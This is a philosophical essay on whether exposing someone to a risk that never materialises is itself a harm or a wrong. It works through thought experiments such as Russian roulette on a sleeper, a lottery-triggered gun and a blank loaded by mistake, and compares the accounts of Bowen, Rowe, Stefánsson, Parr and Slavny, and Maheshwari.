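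Bowen adds that if the compensation a wrongdoer owes depends on how much harm they did, the high-risk victim should receive more, which he finds odd. McCarthy might not find it odd. As Handfield and Pisciotta explain in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, he thinks we can interpret existing practice as holding people liable for imposing risks. But compensation would then depend on the risk the wrongdoer imposed, whether or not that risk was itself a harm, so this doesn't support the totals of 150 and 125. Bowen can also allow that the wrongdoer *wronged* the high-risk victim more, since he denies only that the harm was greater.

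### Absorption

Finkelstein's solution is to count risk harm separately only if the outcome harm never happens. If it does happen, the risk harm is "absorbed into the loss in welfare", and both electrocuted victims suffer a total of 100. Placani agrees and compares risk harm to a seed. Once a plant has grown, the seed is part of it, and we do not count the two separately.

Bowen sees no principled reason why risk harm should last only when things go well. He also thinks absorption just moves the problem. The shock raises the high-risk victim's harm from 50 to 100, a difference of 50, while the same shock raises the low-risk victim's harm from 25 to 100, a difference of 75.

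| | High-risk victim (0.5) | Low-risk victim (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm with the shock, adding risk harm | 150 | 125 |
| Total harm with the shock, absorbing risk harm | 100 | 100 |
| Extra loss from the shock, absorbing risk harm | 50 | 75 |

In general, if the outcome harm is *h* and its probability is *p*, the shock adds only (1 − *p*)*h*. Someone who was 99 percent likely to get the shock would lose almost nothing more by getting it.

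Placani could accept these figures, since the more harm the exposure did, the less was left for the shock to do. She could say that 100 is the right measure of what the wrongdoer did to each victim, because it compares exposure and electrocution with no exposure, while the figures of 50 and 75 compare the shock with exposure alone. This distinction is reasonable, but the counterfactual account also lets us ask how much harm the shock did by itself, and it still harmed the low-risk victim more. Zhou's comparison with how people were before gives the same result if we start from the moment just before the shock. In the hospital, we would have to say that the lightning did less harm to the man who had been standing in the more exposed spot.

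Someone might instead say that, because both people were electrocuted, the probability was really 1 for each. Bowen replies that by the same reasoning the probability was really 0 whenever the harm did not happen. There would then be no risk harm in any case of pure risk, including the sleeper's.

### Pre-emption

A defender could insist that the shock does 100 worth of harm to each victim, even though it leaves one only 50 worse off and the other only 75. Harm sometimes seems greater than the difference it makes. Suppose a woman shoots a man whom her accomplice would otherwise have shot. She surely harms him, although he would have been no better off if she hadn't fired. Her shot pre-empts the accomplice's, and perhaps the electric shock pre-empts the risk harm in the same way.

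This analogy is flawed because the accomplice never fires, so there is no second shooting to count, whereas the electrocuted victims really were at risk. If being at risk is a harm, they had already suffered it by the time the current reached them, and it is hard to see how a later event could pre-empt it. On a causal account of harm such as Zhou's, we can say that the woman harms her victim because she causes his injury, but that does not explain what happens to the risk harm.

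Bowen doubts that anyone can explain this without undermining the claim that risk is harmful. On the desire account, if people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, it makes sense that the desire about risk stops mattering once the harm happens. But then the desire was derivative, and frustrating it did no harm in the first place. If people want to avoid risk for its own sake, that desire is still frustrated after the shock, and there is no obvious reason to stop counting it.

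Bowen concludes that the dignity account also gives the high-risk and low-risk victims different total harms, though it seems more promising because a victim suffers a single insult whether or not the shock follows. Placani holds that exposure to risk sets back a person's dignity before any injury occurs, and a greater risk is presumably a greater insult. The high-risk victim therefore suffers a greater insult as well as the same shock.

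### What a defender could still accept

Unequal totals are less of a problem for the dignity account than for other accounts. It is not absurd to think that the high-risk victim fared slightly worse because the wrongdoer showed more contempt for him. And since nobody insulted the two men struck by lightning, their totals are equal, as they should be. A defender who accepts unequal totals has to give up absorption, along with the intuition that Finkelstein and Placani introduced it to protect. Bowen would still say that the extra contempt increases the wrong but not the harm.

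Someone who wants to count natural risks as harms could instead deny that the harm of a risk grows with its probability. If every serious risk did the same amount of harm, say 10, both electrocuted victims would suffer a total harm of 110. But then a 0.9 chance of electrocution would be no worse for someone than a 0.25 chance. A victim whose risk was just large enough to count as serious would also still have a higher total than one whose risk fell just short.

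Maheshwari's position, that risk harms people only through its effects, avoids the magnitude problem. Suppose a doctor had told the woman about her heart. She might have spent years worrying and given up running, and a later heart attack would not have cancelled those losses. It makes sense to say that she would have suffered more in total than someone who had the same heart attack without warning. But the woman Stefánsson describes never finds out about the risk, so it does not harm her in this way.

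## A gun fired by a lottery machine: when would the harm occur?

A bullet harms its victim at a particular moment. If being at risk is also a harm, we can ask when that harm happens. The revolver is a poor test case, because the cylinder has stopped and the bullet is in its place before the shooter pulls the trigger. Rowe uses a slower device in a case he calls Deadly Bingo. Beth has wired a lottery machine containing twenty balls to a loaded gun, which fires the moment the machine draws ball number 13. The gun points at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and knows nothing about it. Beth turns the machine on and the balls tumble. If it draws a single ball, Adam has a one-in-twenty chance of being shot. Suppose it draws number 7, and Adam never finds out.

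Rowe uses the case against Finkelstein, who thinks only an objective risk can set back a person's interests. Rowe grants that Adam would prefer not to be at risk, so Beth seems to have harmed him by thwarting that preference. But when did she start to harm him?

Beth might have harmed Adam when she set up the machine. Rowe rejects this because there is no risk until she turns it on. That reason is not quite sufficient, since a loaded gun endangers the man in front of it if there is any chance that its owner will use it. But then Adam's risk depends partly on what Beth will decide, and we would have to ask when *that* risk began to harm him.

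The moment of the draw is too late for the risk itself to harm Adam, because the outcome is then settled. If the ball is number 13, the gun fires at the same instant. Stefánsson points out that Adam would then suffer the outcome harm, so this would no longer be a case of pure risk. If the ball is number 7, the danger is over.

The remaining answer, which seems the natural one, is that the harm begins when Beth presses the start button and presumably lasts as long as the balls tumble. Rowe agrees that using the machine is clearly wrong but denies that the tumbling balls affect Adam's interests.

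### The predictor and the guardian

To show this, Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work in the machine and so foresees that the ball that comes out will not be number 13. This knowledge does not affect the balls, and an objective risk does not depend on what anyone believes, so the risk must harm Adam just as much whether or not the predictor is there.

Suppose that Adam has a guardian who looks after his interests and has heard the prediction. Someone offers to remove the risk for a fee. Rowe thinks a rational guardian would pay nothing, because Adam is not going to be shot. Nor would she pay to stop someone from pulling the trigger of a gun she knows is empty. Yet if the risk were itself a harm, she would have a reason to spare Adam from it, other things being equal, just as she would with a bruise.

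This test is weak because the guardian needs a view about what is good for Adam, which is what the dispute is about. Suppose Adam wants, for its own sake, not to be at risk. A guardian who accepts Zhou's view that unwanted risks can harm people might pay a little to satisfy that desire, just as she might pay to prevent a betrayal that he would never discover. But if Bowen is right, Adam wants to avoid the risk only because he wants to avoid the bullet. The guardian already knows that he will avoid it, so she has no reason to pay. Rowe's test is therefore most convincing to people who already agree with Bowen about what we want.

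The guardian might also pay to stop Beth from treating Adam with such contempt. But the guardian would presumably pay as much if ball 13 had rolled under a table without Beth noticing, leaving the machine unable to fire the gun.

A defender of risk harm may object that nobody can predict the draw, and that the risk is harmful because our knowledge is imperfect. Rowe replies that this gives up on objective risk. The harm would then depend on a probability in somebody's mind, which he does not think can set back Adam's interests.

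### If the outcome was already fixed

An older objection, which Stephen Perry raised in 1995, underlies the predictor case. It appeals to determinism, the view that earlier facts and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Handfield and Pisciotta explain that Perry began by asking which kind of probability could be a harm. Suppose that, on the evidence, an act had a 0.25 probability of injuring someone, but the objective probability was zero all along. Perry thought we would say there had seemed to be a risk but was none, so it is not plausible that anyone was harmed. If risk is a harm, then, it must be objective risk.

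Perry understood objective probability as a frequency. On this view, the risk of an act is the proportion of similar acts that cause harm, so it depends on which acts we count as similar. In Russian roulette, about one trigger pull in six fires a bullet. But if determinism is true, we could in principle sort trigger pulls more finely, by the position of the bullet and every other relevant detail, until the gun fired on every pull in a group or on none. The shooter's pull belongs to a group in which the gun never fires, so judged by that group, she imposed no risk.

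Perry thought there was no definite answer to which group is the right one. In practice we use the narrowest group for which we can estimate a frequency, given what we know, and he saw "nothing magical" about that choice. This is a problem for the idea of risk harm. Suppose engineers later learn to predict a lottery draw from the first second of tumbling, and study a recording of Beth's machine. They can now put her draw in a narrower group in which number 13 never comes up. It would be strange if they had discovered that Adam suffered less harm than everyone thought. Handfield and Pisciotta agree that this is odd, though they do not think it makes the idea of risk harm incoherent.

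Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, use determinism against the autonomy account as well. They argue that in a deterministic world, neither lost autonomy nor harm can explain why imposing a pure risk is wrong. If Beth's machine was always going to draw number 7, sitting on the bench was a safe option, and she did not take it away. Oberdiek's hidden trap seems less vulnerable to this argument, because it would have injured anyone who stepped on it, even if it was already settled that nobody would. Nothing comparable is true of the gun, unless Adam could somehow have changed the draw.

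Placani's version of the dignity account is also vulnerable, because it requires the agent to succeed in creating a risk by increasing the likelihood of harm more than trivially. If that likelihood was zero throughout, Beth created no risk. Placani could drop this condition and say that the attempt was insulting enough, but then she would no longer be claiming that the risk was the harm.

According to the student journal Lex Loci (2013), Finkelstein replies that Perry's argument matters only if outcome harms are the only harms that deserve compensation, and so gives us no reason to refuse compensation for risk harm. This does not seem to meet the objection. Perry's point is that there may have been no risk, and nobody can owe Adam compensation for a risk he never faced.

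The dispute matters for public policy because regulators often measure risk by frequencies. The US Supreme Court encouraged this practice in a 1980 case about benzene. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argued that focusing on frequencies has no moral basis and that regulators should stop doing it. He also thought that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

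Determinism is a much weaker objection to the claim that the shooter acted wrongly. Handfield and Pisciotta accept that risk is not itself a harm, but they think that imposing it can be a wrong. They judge whether it was by what a reasonable person could have expected on the evidence available at the time. If physicists later proved that the gun could not have fired, we would still criticize the shooter, because she had no way of knowing that.

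### Chance as the best possible judgment

Stefánsson agrees that, in a deterministic world, Rowe's objections work against risk understood as a frequency. To defend risk harm, he instead follows the philosopher Richard Bradley in defining the chance of an event as how confident an ideal reasoner would be that it will happen after learning every relevant fact that anyone could learn. The ideal reasoner need not exist. The facts about the machine determine what such a reasoner would believe, so the risk to Adam is not just a matter of what Beth believes.

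On this definition, Beth starts to harm Adam when she presses the button, if this makes the chance of drawing number 13 greater than zero. Stefánsson then asks whether a perfect predictor is possible. If one is possible, the best possible judgment about the draw is a certain one, and the chance of number 13 is zero. Adam is then not at risk, so the guardian's refusal to pay is not evidence about whether risk is harmful. If a perfect predictor is not possible, Adam may well be at risk, but Rowe has given no reason to think that the guardian would refuse to pay.

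This is a good answer to Rowe's argument, which depends on Adam facing a real risk while the guardian is certain that Adam is safe. Rowe thinks both can be true because he assumes that events can have chances between zero and one even in a deterministic world. They cannot both be true on Stefánsson's definition.

But if the world is deterministic and perfect prediction is possible, the chance of every event is either zero or one. Nobody then faces a pure risk, because anyone who escapes harm never had a chance of being harmed. Even the woman with the heart condition was never at risk if a predictor could have known that she would avoid severe stress. Stefánsson has successfully defended the claim that risk can be harmful against Rowe's example, but in such a world the claim would not apply to any of the cases that made people interested in it.

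Stefánsson holds that pure risk can be harmful whether or not determinism is true. To find such a risk in a deterministic world, he would need to say that even an ideal reasoner could not know everything. Perhaps nobody could ever measure the balls precisely enough to predict the draw. A fixed limit would partly answer Perry, because building a better camera would not change the harm to Adam. But it would still be odd for Adam's well-being to depend on how precisely the balls can be measured.

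In a footnote, Stefánsson suggests "Humean" theories of chance as another possible reply to Rowe. On these theories, roughly, chances belong to the best overall summary of what happens in the world. Number 13 can then have a one-in-twenty chance even if determinism is true, because a simple summary of lottery draws need not trace the path of every ball. Adam would still be at risk, but Rowe's argument also seems to return. The predictor could know that number 13 would not be drawn even though its chance was still one in twenty, and the guardian would again have no obvious reason to pay.

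The revolver is a harder case for Stefánsson's definition, even without determinism. Once the cylinder stops, anyone could find the bullet by opening the gun. An ideal reasoner would know that the chamber under the hammer was empty, so the chance of killing the sleeper would be practically zero when the shooter pulled the trigger. If the sleeper was ever at risk, it was while the cylinder was spinning, and the shooter might have spun it in the kitchen before she went upstairs. But people who think the sleeper has a complaint surely have in mind what happened in the bedroom.

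Rowe also worries that objective accounts give people little guidance, because we usually cannot find out what objective risk we are imposing on others. Beth can count the balls, but she cannot know what an ideal reasoner would conclude from their exact positions and speeds.

### What the guardian would be paying for

Now suppose nobody could predict the draw, even in principle, because a radioactive source replaces the lottery balls. On most accounts of quantum physics, nothing settles in advance when an atom will decay. Stefánsson notes that Rowe's argument may not make much sense for a process like this, and the objection from determinism does not apply. If the device gives Adam a one-in-twenty chance of being shot, he is really at risk, and any sensible guardian would pay to turn it off.

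But she would do so even if she thought the risk was harmless in itself, because Adam might die. To find out whether she also counts the risk as a harm, we need to know how much she would sacrifice to stop the machine. Suppose his death would be a harm of 100. A one-in-twenty chance of it is an expected harm of 5, so a guardian who cared only about keeping him alive should accept a sacrifice of up to 5. If the risk is also a harm, she should accept more. On Bowen's crude measure, the risk harm is another 5, for a total of 10. If Finkelstein is right that a death would absorb the risk harm, the guardian should count it only in the nineteen cases out of twenty in which Adam survives, which makes the total 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5, or 9.75.

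Either way, she should pay about twice as much as a guardian who only wanted to keep Adam alive, which looks like paying for the same danger twice. Even if she paid more than 5, she might only be cautious. People often pay more for insurance than their expected loss, without thinking that being at risk is a second loss.

What the guardian would hope for afterwards may be more revealing. Suppose she learns the next day that the machine may have run while Adam was on the bench, but that he is unhurt and will never know. If Beth was responsible, the guardian might hope for Adam's sake that it never started, because it is unpleasant to think that he has such an enemy. But if the machine was abandoned and only a short circuit could have started it, it is hard to see what Adam would gain if it had stayed off.

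Rowe says that Adam will either be shot or escape unscathed, and that the probability of being shot does not interfere with his interests. Stefánsson can reply that Adam had an interest in being safe and was not safe while the machine was running. Stefánsson's definition of chance explains how Adam's being unsafe could be a fact about the world, but not why it would be bad for him once the machine had stopped.

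## A blank loaded by mistake: the shooter's fault without any real danger

In the basic case the revolver held a live round, but Rowe describes a case in which it did not. Beth wants to kill Adam, who is enjoying the weather on a park bench, unaware of her. She loads one of the six chambers of a revolver, points it at him and pulls the trigger, reasonably believing that she has a one-in-six chance of success. But the round is a blank. If it had gone off, Adam would have been unharmed, and the smoke would have helped to convince Beth that she had shot him.

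Blanks can kill at close range, so we have to imagine that Beth is some distance away and that her box contained only blanks. If it had also contained live rounds, Adam might have been in danger until she picked out a blank, and anyone who thinks, as Bowen does, that it matters whether he could easily have been hurt could cite that danger. With only blanks in the box, the objective chance that she would shoot him was zero, whether or not determinism is true.

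Beth, unlike the shooter, wants her victim dead, but that desire does not seem to explain why she acts wrongly. Maheshwari describes a version of the basic case in which the shooter plays for fun and does not know that the gun is fake, and she thinks the shooter still acts wrongly. Smith argues that being willing to impose a risk of death for a trivial reward is little better than wanting to impose it.

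### The interference objection

Rowe uses the blank against Oberdiek, who thinks a risk can harm people by making their options unsafe, and who judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. By that standard, Beth exposed Adam to a one-in-six risk of death. Rowe replies that a risk of harm cannot in itself interfere with a person's interests, and so cannot set them back. He calls this the Interference Objection. It seems especially strong here because the risk to Adam exists only in Beth's mind. Oberdiek's hidden trap makes a path unsafe to walk on, but Beth's belief about her gun doesn't make the bench unsafe.

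Someone might object that Adam's interest in having safe options is not a material interest, so it can be set back without anything touching him. Rowe accepts that there are such interests, but he does not see how a probability in Beth's head could make any of Adam's options worse. He also does not think the objection would succeed if Adam noticed the gun. Adam might then be terrified, but the terror would be the harm, and the risk would no longer be pure.

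It is not quite fair to Oberdiek to say that the risk exists only in Beth's mind. Evidence is different from belief, and some of Beth's evidence, such as a "live ammunition" label on the box, exists outside her mind. But this doesn't show that Adam lost a safe option, because the bench was a safe place to sit despite the label.

Stefánsson does not dispute Rowe's verdict on the blank, but he points out that other people's states of mind can sometimes matter to our interests. Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him, even though her love would exist only in her mind. Perhaps he also has an interest in her not wanting him dead. But it is her hostility that would set back this interest, not the one-in-six probability, and she was presumably hostile before she bought the gun.

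Rowe thinks the blank also undermines the dignity account. Beth acts as if Adam's life were hers to take, which may well be an affront to his dignity. But it would be the same affront whether or not the gun could hurt him. So if the affront harms him, the harm comes from her conduct and not from any risk.

Placani avoids this conclusion by assuming that an agent has to succeed in creating a real risk. But her own reasoning makes the assumption hard to defend. She holds that we should judge unfinished acts mainly by the agent's intentions, because people control their intentions but not what results from them. She even says that an agent may be unable to control whether her act produces a risk, let alone a harm. Beth had no more control over what the factory had put in her cartridges than the shooter had over where the cylinder stopped. If luck does not excuse the shooter, it is hard to see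 why it should excuse Beth.

### Four combinations of belief and danger

Danger and the shooter's belief in it normally go together, but when a blank is loaded by mistake, only the belief is present. There can also be danger without the belief. Suppose a man at a children's party takes a revolver out of a box of toys. It looks and feels exactly like a cap gun, and any careful person would take it for one. To amuse the children, he points it at a friend who is dozing in a deckchair and pulls the trigger. The gun is real and has a live round in one of its six chambers, but it only clicks.

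In the table, a gun is dangerous if it has a live round in one chamber and nobody can tell which. In all four cases nobody is hurt and the target never finds out.

| | The shooter reasonably believes the gun could kill | The shooter reasonably believes the gun is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The gun is dangerous** | Roulette on the sleeper: plainly objectionable | A live gun taken for a toy: alarming, but the man is not to blame |
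| **The gun is harmless** | Beth's blank: seems about as bad as real roulette | An actual toy: no objection |

If the danger explained our reactions, we should object to both cases in the top row and to neither in the bottom row. The man at the party would have done something as bad as the shooter did, and Beth would have done nothing worse than play with a toy. Most people would probably say nearly the opposite. Their reactions seem to depend on what the person holding the gun had reason to believe, which supports an evidence-relative reading of the wrong. (Psychologists can test whether people really do react this way.)

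However, the danger does help explain how the man would react in the case of the live gun in the toy box. When he discovers what he was holding, he will be horrified in a different way from the guests who only watched. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". The man might well feel that he has to say something to his friend, although he could not have known the gun was live.

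The signs Smith uses to recognize that a right is being infringed also conflict here. Beth deserves punishment and the man at the party does not, so punishment depends on what the shooter believes. But a guest who knew that the man's "toy" was a real gun could certainly knock it out of his hand, and might be entitled to hurt him if there were no gentler way to stop him. Someone who knew that Beth had loaded a blank would not need to hurt her to protect Adam from that shot. The permission to use force therefore depends on the danger, or at least on what the rescuer knows about it. We could conclude that the man was about to infringe his friend's right without being at fault, or that people may sometimes use force against someone who is not infringing a right.

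### Fault and nothing more

The simplest explanation of the blank case is that Beth was at fault and nothing else needs explaining. The criminal law theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan hold that a person's culpability depends on the risks she believes she is taking with other people's interests. Simons (2010), in *Retributivism Refined*, reports that on their view a person is not criminally culpable if she believes there is no chance of harm, or while she can still prevent the harm by reason and will alone. In one of their examples, a man comes up behind his victim, points a gun and is about to pull the trigger when he hears a police siren and runs away. They think he should not be guilty of a crime.

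This view fits the table well. Beth has pulled the trigger and believes she can no longer affect the outcome, so she is as culpable as she would have been with a live round. The man at the party is not culpable. We can also use Lazar's calculation of how little the shooter values her victim's life, because it depends only on the probability she accepts and her reasons for accepting it, neither of which is changed by a blank.

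The view is harder to accept if we change the toy case so that the man is careless. Suppose the revolver was far too heavy for a toy and he should have noticed, but it never occurred to him that it might be real. Many people would blame him, but Alexander and Ferzan would not, because they think culpability requires awareness of a risk. They describe two parents who leave a small child in a running bath, greet their dinner guests and forget about the child, who drowns. Alexander and Ferzan grant that the parents failed to take proper care but deny that the parents are culpable.

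Similarly, Jotwell explains that Heidi Hurd, Michael Moore and Matt King worry that inadvertent carelessness cannot be morally wrongful. The law is stricter, at least on one reading of a case in which a driver named Dashiell failed to see a mule. On that reading, failing to see the mule was negligence in itself, so he would have been liable even if he had been watching the road as closely as he should. A court that took the same approach to the party might disregard how carefully the man had looked at the gun.

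If Beth's fault is the only thing to object to, Adam has no complaint of his own. Hurd's argument that a risk of a wrong cannot itself be a wrong leads to this conclusion, though Placani opposes that argument. Anyone may condemn Beth as a would-be murderer, but Adam has no more standing to do so than a neighbour who hears the story.

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about the related question of whether negligence has to be negligence *towards* someone. *Negligence in the Air* (Hurd and Moore 2002) takes its title from the English jurist Frederick Pollock's maxim that "negligence in the air" will not do. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo quoted the maxim in the Palsgraf case of 1928. Railway guards had helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package, which contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which injured a woman some distance away. Cardozo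 held that she could not recover damages, because even if the guards had been careless towards the man with the package, they had not been careless towards her.

Hurd and Moore distinguish being simply negligent (*Nx*) from being negligent towards a particular person (*Nxy*) and being negligent towards that person with respect to a particular harm (*Nxyz*). They reject the two narrower versions and argue that we should judge whether conduct is negligent by all its risks together. One of their reasons is that the narrower tests let very blameworthy people avoid paying for harm they have culpably caused.

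Their argument concerns careless people who do cause harm, so it does not settle Beth's case. Because she means to kill Adam, her fault is easier to connect with a particular person than carelessness is. But this connection may not be enough to give him a complaint. We can't describe a man's envy without mentioning the person he envies, yet it does not follow that he has wronged that person.

Suppose the bench holds only a shop-window dummy, and Beth fires her blank at it, reasonably taking it for a stranger. Her beliefs, intentions and character are just as bad as before. Yet there is no one to whom she owes an apology and no one who could forgive her, so fault does not seem to be all that matters. When Adam is on the bench, it seems that he could forgive her and that the neighbour could not.

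A defender of the fault-only view can say that the shooter's apology to Adam would just be a confession to the person with most reason to fear her. That would explain why he should hear it first, but not why forgiving her should be up to him. Still, anyone who already thinks Adam has no complaint may also doubt that he has anything to forgive.

### Wrong on the evidence

Beth may instead have breached a duty to Adam that depended on her evidence and not on what was in the gun. Rowe's position makes sense on this view. He denies that the risk harmed Adam, but he says that Beth wronged Adam by pointing a revolver at him that she believed was loaded, whether or not there was any objective risk. His objection is about harm, so it doesn't count against this claim.

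In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Michael Zimmerman explores some consequences of letting duties depend on evidence and discusses Thomson's stove example. Thomson thought that the woman ought not to have caused her neighbour's death but that she was permitted to turn on the stove. Zimmerman argues that these claims cannot both be true. He accepts that she was permitted to turn on the stove, so he denies that she ought not to have caused the death.

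The stove case belongs in the same cell of the table as the live gun mistaken for a toy, except that in the stove case someone dies. If Zimmerman is right, the man at the party did nothing he should not have done, and this would be true even if the gun had fired and killed his friend. But Beth did something she should not have done, even though her act posed no real danger.

Adam has a complaint only if his *rights* also depend on evidence. Jonathan Quong defends a view of this kind in his work on defensive force. On such a view, Adam has a right that Beth not do anything that, given her evidence, might well kill him, unless she has a good enough reason. Beth infringed that right, whereas the man at the party did not infringe his friend's.

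A person's rights may depend on someone else's evidence, much as whether I lie to you depends on whether I believe what I am saying. If I tell you something false that I have good reason to believe, you may be as misled as you would be by a lie, but you can't complain that I lied to you. Similarly, suppose a stagehand who knows that the gun holds a blank fires it in Adam's direction, from the same spot, for a sound effect. The stagehand moves exactly as Beth did, and the effect on Adam is the same. Strange as it may seem, Adam could still have a complaint against Beth that he doesn't have against the stagehand, because their evidence differed.

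We also have to ask whose evidence counts. Rowe notes that Oberdiek wants us to describe a risk in a way we could justify to both the person imposing it and the victim, so that people cannot play down the risks they impose. These two perspectives may conflict. Suppose Adam sold Beth the box and knows that it contains blanks. On his evidence, he is in no danger. But if he sees her aim at him and pull the trigger, he still seems to have a serious complaint that she tried to kill him. So Beth's evidence is probably the evidence that counts, as long as she has assessed it carefully and honestly.

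This view has difficult implications for the case of the man at the party. If the gun had killed his friend, the friend's family would have to accept that nobody had infringed the friend's rights. They might accept this, as they would if a tree had fallen on him. But if a guest breaks the man's wrist to save the friend, then on this view the guest injures someone who is doing nothing wrong and who seems to keep his right not to be injured. Defenders of evidence-relative rights therefore need another justification for that force, such as that a death is much worse than a broken wrist.

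Even if Beth wronged Adam, he might not be able to sue her. According to Jotwell, Oberdiek claims only that imposing a risk is a prima facie wrong, meaning a wrong unless something justifies it. Some risks may be justified or excused, and private law may provide no remedy for others, as with many moral wrongs.

### What Adam could expect of Beth

The evidence-relative view implies that Beth owed Adam a duty, but it does not explain why she owed it to him. Rahul Kumar explains this using contractualism, the view that we ought to act in ways we could justify to each person affected. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar holds in his 2015 article *Risking and Wronging* that we wrong people when we fail to treat them as having the standing to be owed a justification. Maheshwari reports an earlier version of Kumar's view,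 on which the shooter acts wrongly because she frustrates the sleeper's legitimate expectations about how she should behave.

A legitimate expectation of this sort is an entitlement, not a prediction. Adam was not thinking about Beth, and the sleeper was not thinking about her housemate, but each was entitled to better treatment. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, applies contractualism to people who do not exist yet and so cannot have predicted anything. He argues that a policy that endangers their interests often wrongs them. Some of those people may owe their existence to the policy, which makes it hard for them to say that it left them worse off, and Adam cannot say that Beth left him worse off either.

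Kumar's account easily explains the four combinations. The man at the party can tell his friend that he had every reason to think the gun was a toy, and his friend ought to accept that. Beth can offer Adam no comparable justification. She could tell him that the round was a blank, but she did not know this when she fired, so it cannot have been her reason for thinking the act was all right. Adam therefore has a complaint of his own, because she owed him a justification. When Beth fires at the dummy, she owes no one a justification.

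The obvious reason Adam is entitled to reject a principle that would let people play roulette on strangers is that people who followed it would kill some of those strangers. A principle has to guide people who cannot see inside a cartridge, so it cannot make an exception for blanks that everyone reasonably takes for live rounds. This explains why Beth's act is prohibited, but it also makes Adam's complaint rather indirect, since her act was harmless and is forbidden because similar acts would cause deaths. The contractualist can reply that Adam's complaint is that Beth ignored his claim to a justification, and that the deaths only explain why she had none to give. Even so, the explanation still depends on the reasons against killing people.

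### Passing the buck to killing

Parr and Slavny appeal to those reasons directly. They argue that if an act is wrong, for whatever reason, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. For example, if it is wrong to burn the last copy of a great poem, it is wrong to gamble with it, even though nobody's safety or freedom is at stake. They say that people who impose risks do wrong "when they cast the dice". They object that the harm and autonomy accounts miss the connection between the wrong of an act and the wrong of risking it, because those accounts try to explain the second by something bad about the risk itself.

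Parr and Slavny call their alternative the Buck-Passing Account. Certain facts would make it wrong for Beth to kill Adam, such as that he would lose his life and that she would violate his right not to be killed. On their account, it is wrong for her to risk killing him because doing so raises the probability that these facts will obtain. The account passes the buck in the sense that whatever explains the wrongness of killing also explains the wrongness of risking it.

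Whether Parr and Slavny's account covers the blank depends on the kind of probability it uses. Beth did not raise the objective chance of Adam's death. But Parr and Slavny claim that their account works even in a deterministic world, where, on Perry's view of chance, the objective probability in any case of pure risk is zero. So they presumably mean probability relative to evidence or belief. On that reading, Beth acted wrongly and the man at the party did not, which is the result we wanted.

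Maheshwari agrees with them that the wrongness of killing should explain the wrongness of risking it. She calls this approach "Unificationism" and accounts that leave out the wrongness of killing "Isolationism". But she thinks the Buck-Passing Account is wrong in two ways.

One objection starts from the idea that an intention to kill is part of what makes a killing wrong. If so, the account seems to imply that risking a death is wrong because it makes this intention more likely. That fits a man who tosses a coin and resolves to form and carry out an intention to kill if it lands heads, but not Beth, who intended to kill Adam all along. We hold the intention itself against her, not her making it more likely. Maheshwari makes a similar point about respect. If killing is wrong partly because it breaks a principle that we should treat others with respect, then someone who plays roulette on a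 sleeper has already broken the principle, not just made it more likely that she will.

Parr and Slavny could reply that their definition concerns a *set* of facts. Before Beth pulls the trigger, it is certain that she intends to kill Adam but unlikely that she intends to kill him and he dies. Pulling the trigger raises the probability of this combination, on her evidence, to about one in six. She therefore makes the whole set more likely to obtain, even though one of the facts already obtained. This seems to answer the objection as stated, but it still gives the intention an odd role, since we would normally object to Beth's intention for its own sake, without considering it in combination with Adam's death.

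Maheshwari also objects that the account explains very little. To risk killing someone just *is* to raise the probability of killing him. If we say that this is wrong because it raises the probability of what makes killing wrong, we come close to saying that risking is wrong because it is risking. Parr and Slavny admit that they rely on a basic moral fact that is hard to argue for independently. This does not seem a serious problem, because every explanation has to stop somewhere, and theirs at least identifies which features of the risked act matter.

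### Maheshwari's Simple Account

Maheshwari proposes instead what she calls the Simple Account: when it is wrong to risk killing someone, it is wrong because of the general fact that killing is wrong. The account is meant to overcome a difficulty that Thomson raised about roulette. Thomson said that if there is no bullet under the firing pin, I do not harm you, so nobody can cite my harming you to show that I infringed your rights. Maheshwari answers that Thomson considered only a *particular* moral fact, the wrongness of a killing that never took place. The *general* fact that killing is wrong does not depend on anyone being killed, so it can explain why the game is wrong even though the gun did not fire.

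The account can easily include intentions and disrespect, because it makes no claim about how likely they are. If an intention to kill helps make killing wrong, it can help make risking a death wrong in the same direct way. Where talking about probabilities makes more sense, as with the loss of Adam's life, she can use Parr and Slavny's explanation.

She adds that the account applies to the fake gun as well as the real one, since killing is just as wrong in both cases. But some of her supporting arguments fit a fake gun badly. One appeals to the everyday answer that the sleeper could have died, which is false with a fake gun or Beth's blank unless "could have" means "could have, for all the shooter knew".

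The same problem affects a comparison Maheshwari draws from the philosopher Matthew Hanser, who judges unfinished acts by what they would have become. Pulling the trigger of a loaded revolver can be the beginning of a killing, but Beth's gun could at most have made a loud noise. Hanser's idea may still apply to Beth, since she was certainly *trying* to kill Adam. But a shooter who plays for fun with a fake gun is not trying to kill anyone, and nothing she does could turn into a killing. Maheshwari concedes that imposing a risk is not always an unfinished killing, but then the comparison gives her little help with the playful shooter, the case where she needs it most.

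The live gun taken for a toy shows that the Simple Account can't sort the cases on its own. The man at the party really did endanger his friend, and killing is as wrong in his case as in any other. Maheshwari assumes that a particular risk is wrong and explains why. She does not claim that the wrongness of killing settles which risks are wrong, and she accepts that we may offer a starving person food despite a slight chance of food poisoning. She could say that the man acted wrongly in light of the facts but not his evidence, while Beth acted wrongly in light of her evidence but not the facts. But we would still have to appeal to their evidence to explain why we blame only Beth.

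The Simple Account does not by itself give Adam a complaint either. "Killing is wrong" does not mention him, and the neighbour can appeal to it just as he can. "Burning great poems is wrong" has the same form. It might explain why someone should not gamble with the last copy of a poem, but no one could demand an apology for the gamble.

Maheshwari could start instead from the claim that killing a person wrongs *that person*, and conclude that risking someone's death wrongs the person who might have died. This seems a natural extension of her view. But Adam could not have died, so she would have to say that he was wronged because, on Beth's evidence, he might have died. Her account would then be very close to the evidence-relative one, but it would also use the wrongness of killing to explain why the evidence matters.

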